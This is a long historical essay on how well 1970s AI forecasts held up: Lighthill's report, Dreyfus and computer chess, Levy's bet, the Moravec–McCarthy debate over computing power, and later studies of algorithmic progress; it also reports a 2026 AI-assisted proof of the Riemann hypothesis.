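| The 1970s were the wrong decade to start on teaching programs that compose their own material | Teaching programs still relied on stored material | Khan Academy introduced a conversational tutor in 2023 |

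Lighthill was right about teaching programs, and his forecast about speech held for almost exactly 25 years. His forecast about translation was the first to fail. Lam found by 1990 that machine translation had turned out better than Lighthill expected, largely through conventional programming and ever larger dictionaries. This was at least consistent with Lighthill's view that ordinary engineering would do better than AI.

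Lighthill's doubts about learning were a more serious mistake. He thought a machine could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Engineers eventually solved speech recognition by training statistical models on large collections of recordings, and later translation systems also learned from examples.

The network that read cheques also fits his scheme poorly, because he expected the exchange of ideas between categories A and C to fade. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T built it from layers of simple units that each respond to a small patch of the image. The design goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex of cats. Lighthill listed Hubel among the people who had helped him, and praised discoveries about the visual cortex as work that had needed no computer models. Twenty-four years later,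 ideas from that part of category C were helping to solve a problem in category A that he had called out of reach.

Lighthill expected AI to split as a result, with A joining engineering, C joining biology and psychology, and B losing prestige and then money. In a 1986 interview he claimed that AI had developed "very much as I forecast", while Michie wrote in 1990 that the prediction had not come true. There is evidence for both views. By 1997 researchers in speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences, and many of them avoided the term artificial intelligence. Lighthill was partly responsible for this, at least in Britain, where according to Michie the Alvey officials took care to call the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems". But AI was still a recognisable field, and the split began to reverse after 2017, as researchers adopted the same kind of neural network, the transformer,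 for text, images and speech.

Lighthill's best forecast was about general learning systems. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect a twentieth-century program that could learn over a wide field, with a large body of knowledge. Other "able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened. Lighthill's forecast held. The first programs that clearly fit his description were large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, which learned from huge quantities of text and could attempt many tasks without separate programming for each.

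Lighthill was also right that nobody would get to wide-ranging conversation by enlarging SHRDLU. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend its methods far beyond a table top. He wrongly inferred that this might put computer use of language over a wide field out of practical reach, because language models use a different method. He also suspected, with some hedging, that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself, and that suspicion has held up poorly. McCarthy's expectations about method were not much more accurate. He reported in his review that most AI researchers thought they needed more progress on how to represent knowledge before machines could acquire much of it on their own, but language models acquired theirs before anyone had worked out a general way to write it down.

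Theorem proving is the best test of Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion, because he named it as an area where the explosion had wiped out the gains from faster computers. His judgement held for almost 25 years. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The program used a long search with general logical rules, the approach Lighthill thought had failed. However, such successes were rare for decades afterwards.

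On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

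The time needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially. No computer could have found this proof by trying every possibility, so Lighthill's premise stands. He also expected theorem provers to improve through closer observation of how mathematicians work, and Claude had learned from a great deal of written mathematics. He did not foresee that a machine could do most of that observing itself, in many subjects at once, or that the extra computing power he had discounted would make this possible.

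## Did faster computers or better ideas win at chess?

Chess is a clearer test of Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion than theorem proving, because anyone can count the possible moves and measure how well a program plays. Both sides cited chess in 1973. Lighthill wrote that after about 25 years of work the best programs played only as well as experienced amateurs, and that even this depended on chess knowledge people had put into them. McCarthy and Michie had bet money that a program would beat a strong human player by 1978. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier made the most detailed argument that chess programs would fail.

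### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined the words of a chess player who had thought aloud while choosing a move. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended. He then worked out what would happen if he pushed a pawn, the bishop retreated and he gave check with his queen. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out".

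Computers could count out, but Dreyfus argued that zeroing in was a different process and could not simply be very fast, unconscious counting. If a player could count quickly and accurately without being aware of it, he would have no reason to stop at the rook and carry on slowly and consciously. Dreyfus thought that players take in cues from all over the board without attending to them one by one, and that these cues make some areas look promising or dangerous. In support, he could cite his opponents Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program and estimated that people consider well under 100 positions before a move.

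Programs had to rely on heuristics instead, and Dreyfus wrote that every known chess heuristic either threw out some good moves or left the combinatorial explosion in place. Recent results supported him. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, and he wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus put chess and go in a class of activities where significant progress would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example.

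In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who worked with Minsky, had arranged the game and described the aftermath in a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). The SIGART Newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the remark described existing programs and was not a prediction. That was fair, but his claim about a different sort of computer was a prediction. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus's method for finding the limits of computers had already failed once. If it did not, even though it played respectable tournament chess, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and most AI researchers were aiming lower than that.

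Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack proved little about how masters see the board, because he was an amateur. In *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), he called himself "a rank amateur" and added that Mac Hack had since stopped improving and had lost all its tournament games for two years. He rated the best computer play as class C at most, the level of a middling club player in the American system. Some of his opponents had exaggerated much more than he had. Dreyfus quotes Michie as writing in 1968 that machines could already play "at championship level".

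Papert's other objections were stronger. He argued that a player's impression of his own thinking does not show how a machine must reach the same result. People seem to play checkers by intuition too, yet a simple search program by Arthur Samuel had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Dreyfus had explained this by saying that a checkers program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. Papert replied that no computer could. With his figure of seven legal moves per position, there are about 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves. Examining a million a second would take 2,500 years. Chess, with about thirty legal moves per position by Papert's count, was therefore harder than checkers only in degree.

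Papert also complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without ever asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

### What a thousandfold gain in speed buys

The standard method of computer chess goes back to a 1950 article by Claude Shannon, described in Ensmenger's history of the field, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. Programmers count this depth in plies, or single moves by one player. The program then scores each final position, for instance nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, with adjustments for well-placed pieces. Finally, it works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player always chooses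 their best move, a procedure called minimax. Shannon expected a program that examined every move to be slow and weak, and preferred one that followed only the promising lines, as masters do.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,225 sequences of two plies (one move by each player) and 1.8 billion of six. A thousandfold gain in speed lets a program search about 1.9 plies deeper (log 1,000 / log 35), which is less than one extra move for each player.

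A refinement called alpha-beta pruning roughly doubles the gain. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines wins its queen, it can reject the new move at once, because one good reply is enough to refute it. The other 34 replies don't matter. The program still chooses a move exactly as good as if it had examined everything. It saves the most work if it happens to try the best moves first. In that ideal case the number of final positions at an even depth *n* falls from 35^*n* to about twice 35^(*n*/2):

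| Depth in plies | Plain search | Ideal alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35, so a thousandfold gain in speed adds at most 3.9 plies. Dreyfus's objection that heuristics throw out good moves does not apply to alpha-beta pruning, which never discards a move that could have changed the program's choice. The number of positions to search still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly.

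Whether four plies are a lot depends on how much they improve the program's play. Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, measured this with Belle, a machine he built with Joe Condon that could only play chess. Belle searched 200 positions a second as ordinary software and about 160,000 with purpose-built circuits, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. *a short history of computer chess* gives a speed of about 5,000 for supercomputers of the time. Belle cost only $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At Belle's speed, an eight-ply search would take about 19 seconds with ideal pruning and more than five months with none.

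In the late 1970s Thompson had versions of Belle that searched to different depths play each other in matches of twenty games. The version that searched four plies ahead scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply version, a lead of about 240 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The five-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply version, a lead of about 170 points. Twenty games are too few for precise figures, but the results roughly fit a rule proposed by the computer scientist Monty Newborn, that a program gains 100 points each time its speed doubles. By that rule, an extra ply is worth about 250 points if it takes 5.5 times the work. In a longer series, with depths up to nine plies, Thompson found that the gains shrank once programs reached about 2,000 points, the level of a strong club player. He still estimated in the early 1980s that a program searching 12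 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

A thousandfold gain in speed is ten doublings, or 1,000 rating points by Newborn's rule. That is about the difference between a class C amateur and a grandmaster. Even at half that rate, the gain would turn a strong club player into a grandmaster. Lighthill's reasoning about the combinatorial explosion gave the right number of extra plies, but a few extra plies make a chess program much stronger. Because computer speed was growing exponentially, programs could gain a ply every few years.

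### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet McCarthy £500 that he was wrong, and Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Papert and a fourth researcher, Ed Kozdrowicki, joined later, and according to the Chess Programming Wiki the stakes more than doubled.

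By June 1973 McCarthy had lost confidence, writing in the *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report* that a win over Levy by 1978 "now appears doubtful". Lighthill held that a program's strength depended on its method of scoring positions. McCarthy answered that early programmers had wrongly guessed the same, and that the choice of which lines to examine mattered more. A strong player has an idea, such as trapping a piece, and looks only at moves that bear on it. McCarthy expected much better programs once researchers could define a chess idea and give such ideas to a machine.

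The next advance came later in 1973, when Chess 4.0, a program from Northwestern University, won the American computer championship by using alpha-beta pruning to examine every move to a fixed depth, rather than only the promising ones. Ensmenger writes that programmers then almost completely abandoned the selective approach that Shannon had preferred. The simpler full search was easy to program, and it played better on every new computer without anyone having to discover anything new about chess.

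The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that he saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, which ran on a Control Data supercomputer, in Toronto. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the match. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3.5 to 1.5. Levy had won the bet, but a computer had beaten him in one game under match conditions.

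Levy beat another supercomputer program, Cray Blitz, in 1984. That year a panel of experts at a computing conference disagreed about whether a machine would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1989 Levy lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University with its own chess chip. He was out of practice and made many blunders, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, but Deep Thought had already beaten a grandmaster in a tournament the year before.

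The win that McCarthy had expected within ten years took 21. Levy had made forecasts too, in 1973. He wrote that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years, and he was right by about a year. He was also tempted to speculate that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and he thought an electronic world champion was science fiction. Levy knew both chess and chess programs well, and his forecasts held for fifteen years, but he badly misjudged the ten years after that.

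Members of the Deep Thought team joined IBM and built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It used 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers later reported that it ordinarily searched about 12 plies deep, and much deeper along forcing lines, so Thompson's estimate was very good. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times faster than Belle, or a little over ten doublings in speed. Belle had played at about 2,250 points and Kasparov's rating was around 2,800, so each doubling brought a little over 50 points, about half of what Newborn's rule implied. Some of that gain came from a better method of scoring positions, which IBM's team had worked on with grandmasters.

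McCarthy was unhappy with how computers had won. In a 1997 article that Ensmenger quotes, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. He said this would have produced some science, but mostly very fast fruit flies.

### Modern programs on old machines

Better software could have achieved Deep Blue's victory with far less hardware. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in 10,000 simulated games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. He limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine instead of running it on old machines, then used old speed tests to work out which computers would have managed that number in the time allowed.

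With less computing power, the modern chess program Stockfish played less well, and at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS) it fell to Kasparov's level, which Hippke took as a rating of 2,850. An ordinary 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor ran at about 70 MIPS, so with the right program, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimated that the advantage of modern software was equal to about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

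The exact date is uncertain because Hippke gave the simulated old machines as much memory as the new one, while participants in the computer-chess forum discussion *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalled that a typical 486 had only 4 to 8 megabytes. One of them estimated that a later version of Stockfish would play at 2,900 to 2,950 points on a slow Pentium, a processor of the mid-1990s. That is close to Hippke's result, though it is also only an estimate. Hippke also tried the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). An old program called Rebel 6 played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer and lost every one. Modern hardware clearly could not make up the difference between the programs, but the size of that difference can't be measured from a match in which Rebel 6 never won or drew.

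Speed still mattered. Stockfish was rated about 3,400 points on 2019 hardware running at roughly 100,000 MIPS. Cutting that speed by a factor of about 1,500 lowered its rating by 550 points, or about 50 points for each halving. This is close to the rate of change between Belle and Deep Blue.

Much of the improvement in software came from a return to selective search. Modern programs still consider every move at first, but they look less deeply at moves that seem unpromising. In *Computer Chess Strength*, another forum discussion, a participant estimated that an extra ply adds only about 50 points, because a selective search can miss things, but wrote that the extra ply often takes less than twice the time. McCarthy's belief that a program's choice of lines matters most was therefore sounder than it looked in the 1970s and 1980s. But programs mostly choose lines using general rules, such as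 looking less deeply at moves that come late in their list, and these rules have little to do with the chess ideas he had in mind.

Hippke's experiment shows what software a 1994 computer could have run, but programmers in 1994 may not have been able to write it. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes by having the old and new versions play thousands of games on volunteers' computers. Many of the improvements add only a few rating points each, and nobody could have detected them without a lot of cheap computing. Some of the progress that Hippke's method attributes to software therefore also depended on faster hardware.

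### Programs that learned to zero in

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess. It played millions of games against itself and used them to train a neural network. The network estimates who is likely to win from a given position and which moves deserve attention, and the program mainly searches those moves. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

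AlphaZero's network does much of what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in. He was right that strong chess involves more than counting out, and that the programs of 1965 could not zero in. But AlphaZero runs on digital computers, which he had said could not do so either. The summary of his 1965 paper says that progress in these areas must await computers "of an entirely different sort", which is hard to reconcile with the claim by some of his defenders that he was criticising only the programming methods of his day. His prediction about chess had failed by 1997 in any case, when Deep Blue beat the world champion almost entirely by counting out.

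AlphaZero also examines far more positions than any person does. A network that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 came closer to Dreyfus's picture of an expert, because it chose its moves without searching through sequences of replies. It reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. However, it had learned to judge positions from scores that Stockfish produced by searching.

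Dreyfus's argument holds up better for go, which has several times as many legal moves as chess. In 2011 Ensmenger wrote that the best go programs still played only like advanced amateurs and that the methods that had worked in chess were of little use. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, but it needed more than faster search. It used networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself.

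AlphaZero is stronger evidence against Lighthill's argument than Deep Blue is. Deep Blue's builders put in a good deal of human chess knowledge, as he would have expected, although its speed also helped it achieve much more than he thought possible. AlphaZero learned for itself which moves to examine and how to judge a position. In effect it created its own heuristics, which even Sutherland had not known how to make a program do. The method took enormous computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the practice games.

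Chess may have depended on computing speed more than most of AI did. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided chess because they thought it was limited by speed, and had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in chess could then follow the speed of computers even if progress in the rest of AI did not. Moravec replied that other researchers had rarely had the chance to find out whether faster computers would help them. Chess programmers had been able to use supercomputers while the manufacturers were testing them for delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories, and hardly anyone else in AI could afford such machines.

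## Was AI short of ideas or short of computing power?

Moravec thought that a shortage of computing power held back most of AI, not only chess. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he blamed the field's disappointing progress largely on computers that were about a million times less powerful than the human brain. McCarthy, his doctoral adviser at Stanford, replied within three weeks with a page of mostly critical comments. The two men disagreed about what researchers lacked, though neither doubted that a machine could be intelligent.

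Moravec began by arguing that intelligence had evolved more than once. He described a filmed octopus that worked out how to uncork a bowl and eat the lobster inside, though the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had only a primitive net of nerves. He also said that birds had evolved their intelligence separately from mammals. If evolution had produced intelligence more than once by trial and error, he reasoned, it couldn't be as hard to design as people assumed, so something else must be missing.

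### Two estimates of the gap

Moravec based his first estimate on vision, the problem he worked on. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as an image of a million pixels. Groups of neurons near the retina apply simple operations to the image, such as picking out edges or movement. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one such operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand of them on each image. The eye takes in about ten images a second, so the brain would perform 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

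He then divided by ten, because a program could skip some operations on some parts of the image, and rounded the answer down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

For this estimate, Moravec assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, which scientists understood much better. He also assumed tightly written machine code. With a slow version of Lisp, the usual language of AI, he would have needed 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. Far fewer would have been enough if engineers had rebuilt the machines' parts into circuits for vision.

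His second estimate covered the whole brain. He measured computing power by how many states a system could move to, and how quickly. If a system can reach any of *N* equally likely states in *t* seconds, its power is log₂*N* / *t* bits per second.

| | PDP-10 (KA10 model) | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | one instruction, out of 2²⁷ possible ones | 40 billion neurons, each firing or not firing |
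| Time for one change | a millionth of a second | a thousandth of a second |
| Computing power | 27 million bits per second | 40 trillion bits per second |

Moravec lowered the PDP-10's figure to 8.5 million bits per second because many sequences of instructions give the same result in a different order. He then added a little for data from a disk and put the limit at 10 million. By these numbers the brain was four million times as powerful as the PDP-10, though he called it about a million.

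Here he assumed that the brain computes with its neurons and their connections, not with chemical codes inside the cells, and that it uses its neurons fairly efficiently. He also treated a neuron as a simple switch. Real neurons rarely fire close to a thousand times a second, which makes his figure too high, but each one also combines signals from thousands of others, which could make the figure too low. More basically, his formula measures unpredictability, so a device that produces random numbers would score well without solving anything.

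One of Moravec's calculations shows how much the answer depends on the method. If people could rewire a computer with 100,000 switching elements for every new task, its potential power would be a trillion bits per second, and the brain would be 40 times as powerful. Moravec acknowledged that much of the gap arose because a general-purpose computer has to execute instructions one at a time. His two estimates also agree less closely than they seem to, since one is for vision alone and the other is for the entire brain.

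### Flight, brute force and McCarthy's reply

Moravec compared AI with the invention of the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but flying without a light, powerful engine was "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings after some experience with bad aeroplanes. He believed that "known brute force solutions" existed for most AI problems and that only weak computers made them impractical. In his view, researchers were spending their time looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. Faster machines would let them try competing methods and learn from the results.

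The history of flight only partly supports Moravec. George Cayley described an aeroplane with fixed wings in 1799 but had no engine light enough to power one. Moravec gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of too little power, but Langley later built a piloted machine with a 52-horsepower petrol engine, and it crashed into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had tested some 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learned to control gliders before they added an engine.

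McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the computing power. He also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for. These views are compatible because a faster computer can help people find the right program even if the finished program doesn't need it.

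Nobody has shown whether a PDP-10 could run a program with human-level intelligence. McCarthy's doubt about a billionfold increase has held up well. By about 2022 a single AI chip could do more than a billion times as many operations per second as a PDP-10, but that much extra speed would let the robot that searches blindly through its plans look only about 13 steps further.

McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions were known "simply false". If Moravec had known which operations to apply, he could have demonstrated the solution on a single photograph, since a computer too slow to steer a vehicle can still interpret one image slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that the newer KL10 would need only about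 nine hours.

This was the strongest argument in the exchange, but it left out the computing time needed to find the solution. Nobody in 1976 knew the right thousand operations, and testing one candidate set on 100 images would have taken half a year on a PDP-10 that nobody else was using.

McCarthy liked to put his side of the argument as a joke. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates one version to 1978, in which AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays" and 0.3 of the funding of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered it as two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy urged researchers to separate what a machine has to know from how it should search, and to work on knowledge first. He regretted that he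 had not convinced many others. In written answers for a 1987 interview, *AI: The Second Wave*, he still thought that some of the conceptual problems were "not even formulated", and pointed out that it had taken a century to get from Mendel's work on heredity to the genetic code.

### Why laboratory computers stayed near 1 MIPS

Moravec recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) until around 1990. Improvements in hardware made these machines cheaper instead of faster. The price of a computer of this speed fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. Researchers who got their own workstation had only about ten times as much computing power as when they shared a machine.

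The main obstacle was money. In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec wrote that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a KA10 but cost around $10 million, compared with $500,000 for a new KA10 system. Even one of these would have given a laboratory only a ten-thousandth of his target. He also accused his colleagues of sweeping the shortage "under the rug". He thought they saw nothing they could do about it and feared that AI would lose funding if it looked impractical.

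Moravec gave further reasons in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. McCarthy and others had believed more computing power was unnecessary and had passed this attitude on to generations of students. Robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers could do the same work for less. The largest such effort was the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. Moravec spent part of a 1992 sabbatical trying to run a robot program on a model with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated slowly, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

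Hanson asked whether Moravec would therefore fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through a simple model with 1,000 researchers, a fixed budget and computers that halved in price every year. Firing half the staff and doubling the computing power of those who remained would make the necessary hardware available one year sooner. Keeping only ten people would make it available six years sooner, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to make use of it. He still thought computing power set the pace, though he accepted that progress also depended on luck and on how many people were trying things.

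### Vision after the power arrived

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won, by a wide margin, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their neural network, AlexNet, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in five or six days on two graphics cards. Each card could do up to about 1.6 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Moravec put the PDP-10 at a million a second, so one card was equivalent to about 1.6 million PDP-10s, which happens to match his first estimate for human vision.

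A rough calculation supports part of each man's argument. Once trained, AlexNet needs about 700 million multiplications and as many additions to classify a photograph. A KA10 could do that arithmetic in about two and a half hours if it could store the network's 60 million numerical settings, more than 200 times as many as its memory could hold. So McCarthy was right that a slow computer could demonstrate a good vision program. But training AlexNet took about 230 quadrillion multiplications and as many additions, which would have taken a KA10 some 90,000 years, so researchers needed the extra power far more to find the program than to run it.

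AlexNet used the same basic design as the network that LeCun and his colleagues had built to read cheques in the 1990s, but it was larger. Researchers had the main idea for this problem long before they had enough computing power and labelled photographs to show what it could do.

Rich Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, made a general argument from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. He described the same pattern in chess, go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that uses much more computation. Sutton thought researchers made this mistake because they planned as if their computers would stay the same, although computing kept getting cheaper. He thought search and learning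 were the two methods that could make use of unlimited computing power.

Sutton was arguing about which ideas are worth having, and the search and learning he favoured are themselves ideas. His advice conflicts with McCarthy's programme because Sutton thought the contents of minds were far too complex for people to write down. He wanted researchers to build only methods that could discover such knowledge.

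The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a few days later that people had not stopped putting their knowledge into programs. Networks like AlexNet can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture partly because their designers built that ability into the structure. People also choose the design for each problem and prepare the training data. Sutton's argument is weaker because he picked his four examples after he knew how they had turned out. Even chess supports him only partly, since Hippke found that better software mattered a great deal there too.

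### Measuring the two contributions

Researchers can measure the contributions of ideas and computing power in language models because developers have trained hundreds of them with different methods and amounts of computation. They usually estimate how much more computation an old method would need to match a new one. If it would need ten times as much, the new method counts as a tenfold gain.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months, much faster than hardware improved under Moore's law. Even so, they attributed only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in performance to better algorithms, and 60 to 95 percent to larger models and more data, both of which require more computation.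 They estimated each factor's share by averaging what it added across the different orders in which the factors could be introduced. A summary of the study published under the same title by Epoch AI, a research group, puts the contribution of algorithms at about half that of extra computation.

Both figures treat algorithms and computation as separate contributions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model and replaced its improvements with older techniques, mostly one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

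The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated these trends to the scale of the leading models of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
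| Better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6 times |
| Combined | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total when measured logarithmically. The combined figure is well below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same period. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

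If these results are right, nobody can cleanly divide the credit between ideas and computing power. The transformer was an idea, but most of its value appeared only when developers used it with a lot of computing power. Researchers in 1976 could hardly have discovered that value by experiment, because a KA10 would have needed more than 800 years to perform even 10¹⁶ operations, the point from which Gundlach and colleagues began to measure the trends. Scale also affects how fast algorithms seem to improve. A series of ever larger models that all use the same methods appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

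However, the largest network in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computation. The study also left out improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed published advances and concluded that important ones had needed a lot of computation to develop and test. But Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that, in contests to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, most of the progress with medium-sized models came from scaling up inventions that had already worked on small ones. Researchers can therefore find some useful ideas with modest resources, although even the small contests use hardware billions of times faster than a PDP-10.

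Data may matter more than either side in 1976 expected. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should count data as a third factor, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers now filter web text carefully and train models on text written by other models. A small model can learn from a larger one in this way with much less computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of the computation. But someone first had to train the larger model, so part of the saving depends on computation that the 3 percent figure leaves out.

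Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since become much less sure of the numbers. In his review of the evidence, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. His own guess, which includes the effect of better data, is a factor of ten, and he thinks it 80 percent likely that the true figure is between two and fifty. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If Ho's guess is right, methods and data would account for about 62 percent of recent progress on a logarithmic scale. His range of two to fifty gives shares from 33 to 73 percent. Some of the progress attributed to methods would still depend on the growth in computing power if the transformer's advantage increases with scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest.

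## Did forecasters underestimate how fast computers would become cheap and small?

Moravec's solution to AI's problems depended on cheap computers, and in 1976 he predicted that they would be cheap enough within ten years. His forecast was far too optimistic, and so were several others by people who knew the hardware well. People often say that computers arrive sooner, smaller and cheaper than anyone expects, and they have many embarrassing quotations to support this, but these forecasts show that it isn't a reliable rule.

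### The famous quotations

In March 1949 *Popular Mechanics* wrote that future computers might have only 1,000 vacuum tubes and weigh only 1.5 tons. The remark is genuine, but people usually leave out the first half of the sentence, which makes the comparison with ENIAC and appears in the Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons*. ENIAC, which the US Army used to calculate firing tables, had 18,000 tubes and weighed 30 tons. The forecast came true within seven years, even for machines that still used tubes. By 1956 customers could buy the LGP-30, which had 113 tubes and weighed about 800 pounds. The largest computers never shrank. Jaguar, the world's fastest around 2010, weighed almost 200 tons, according to TechRadar's *Computers in the future will weigh no more than 1.5 tons*.

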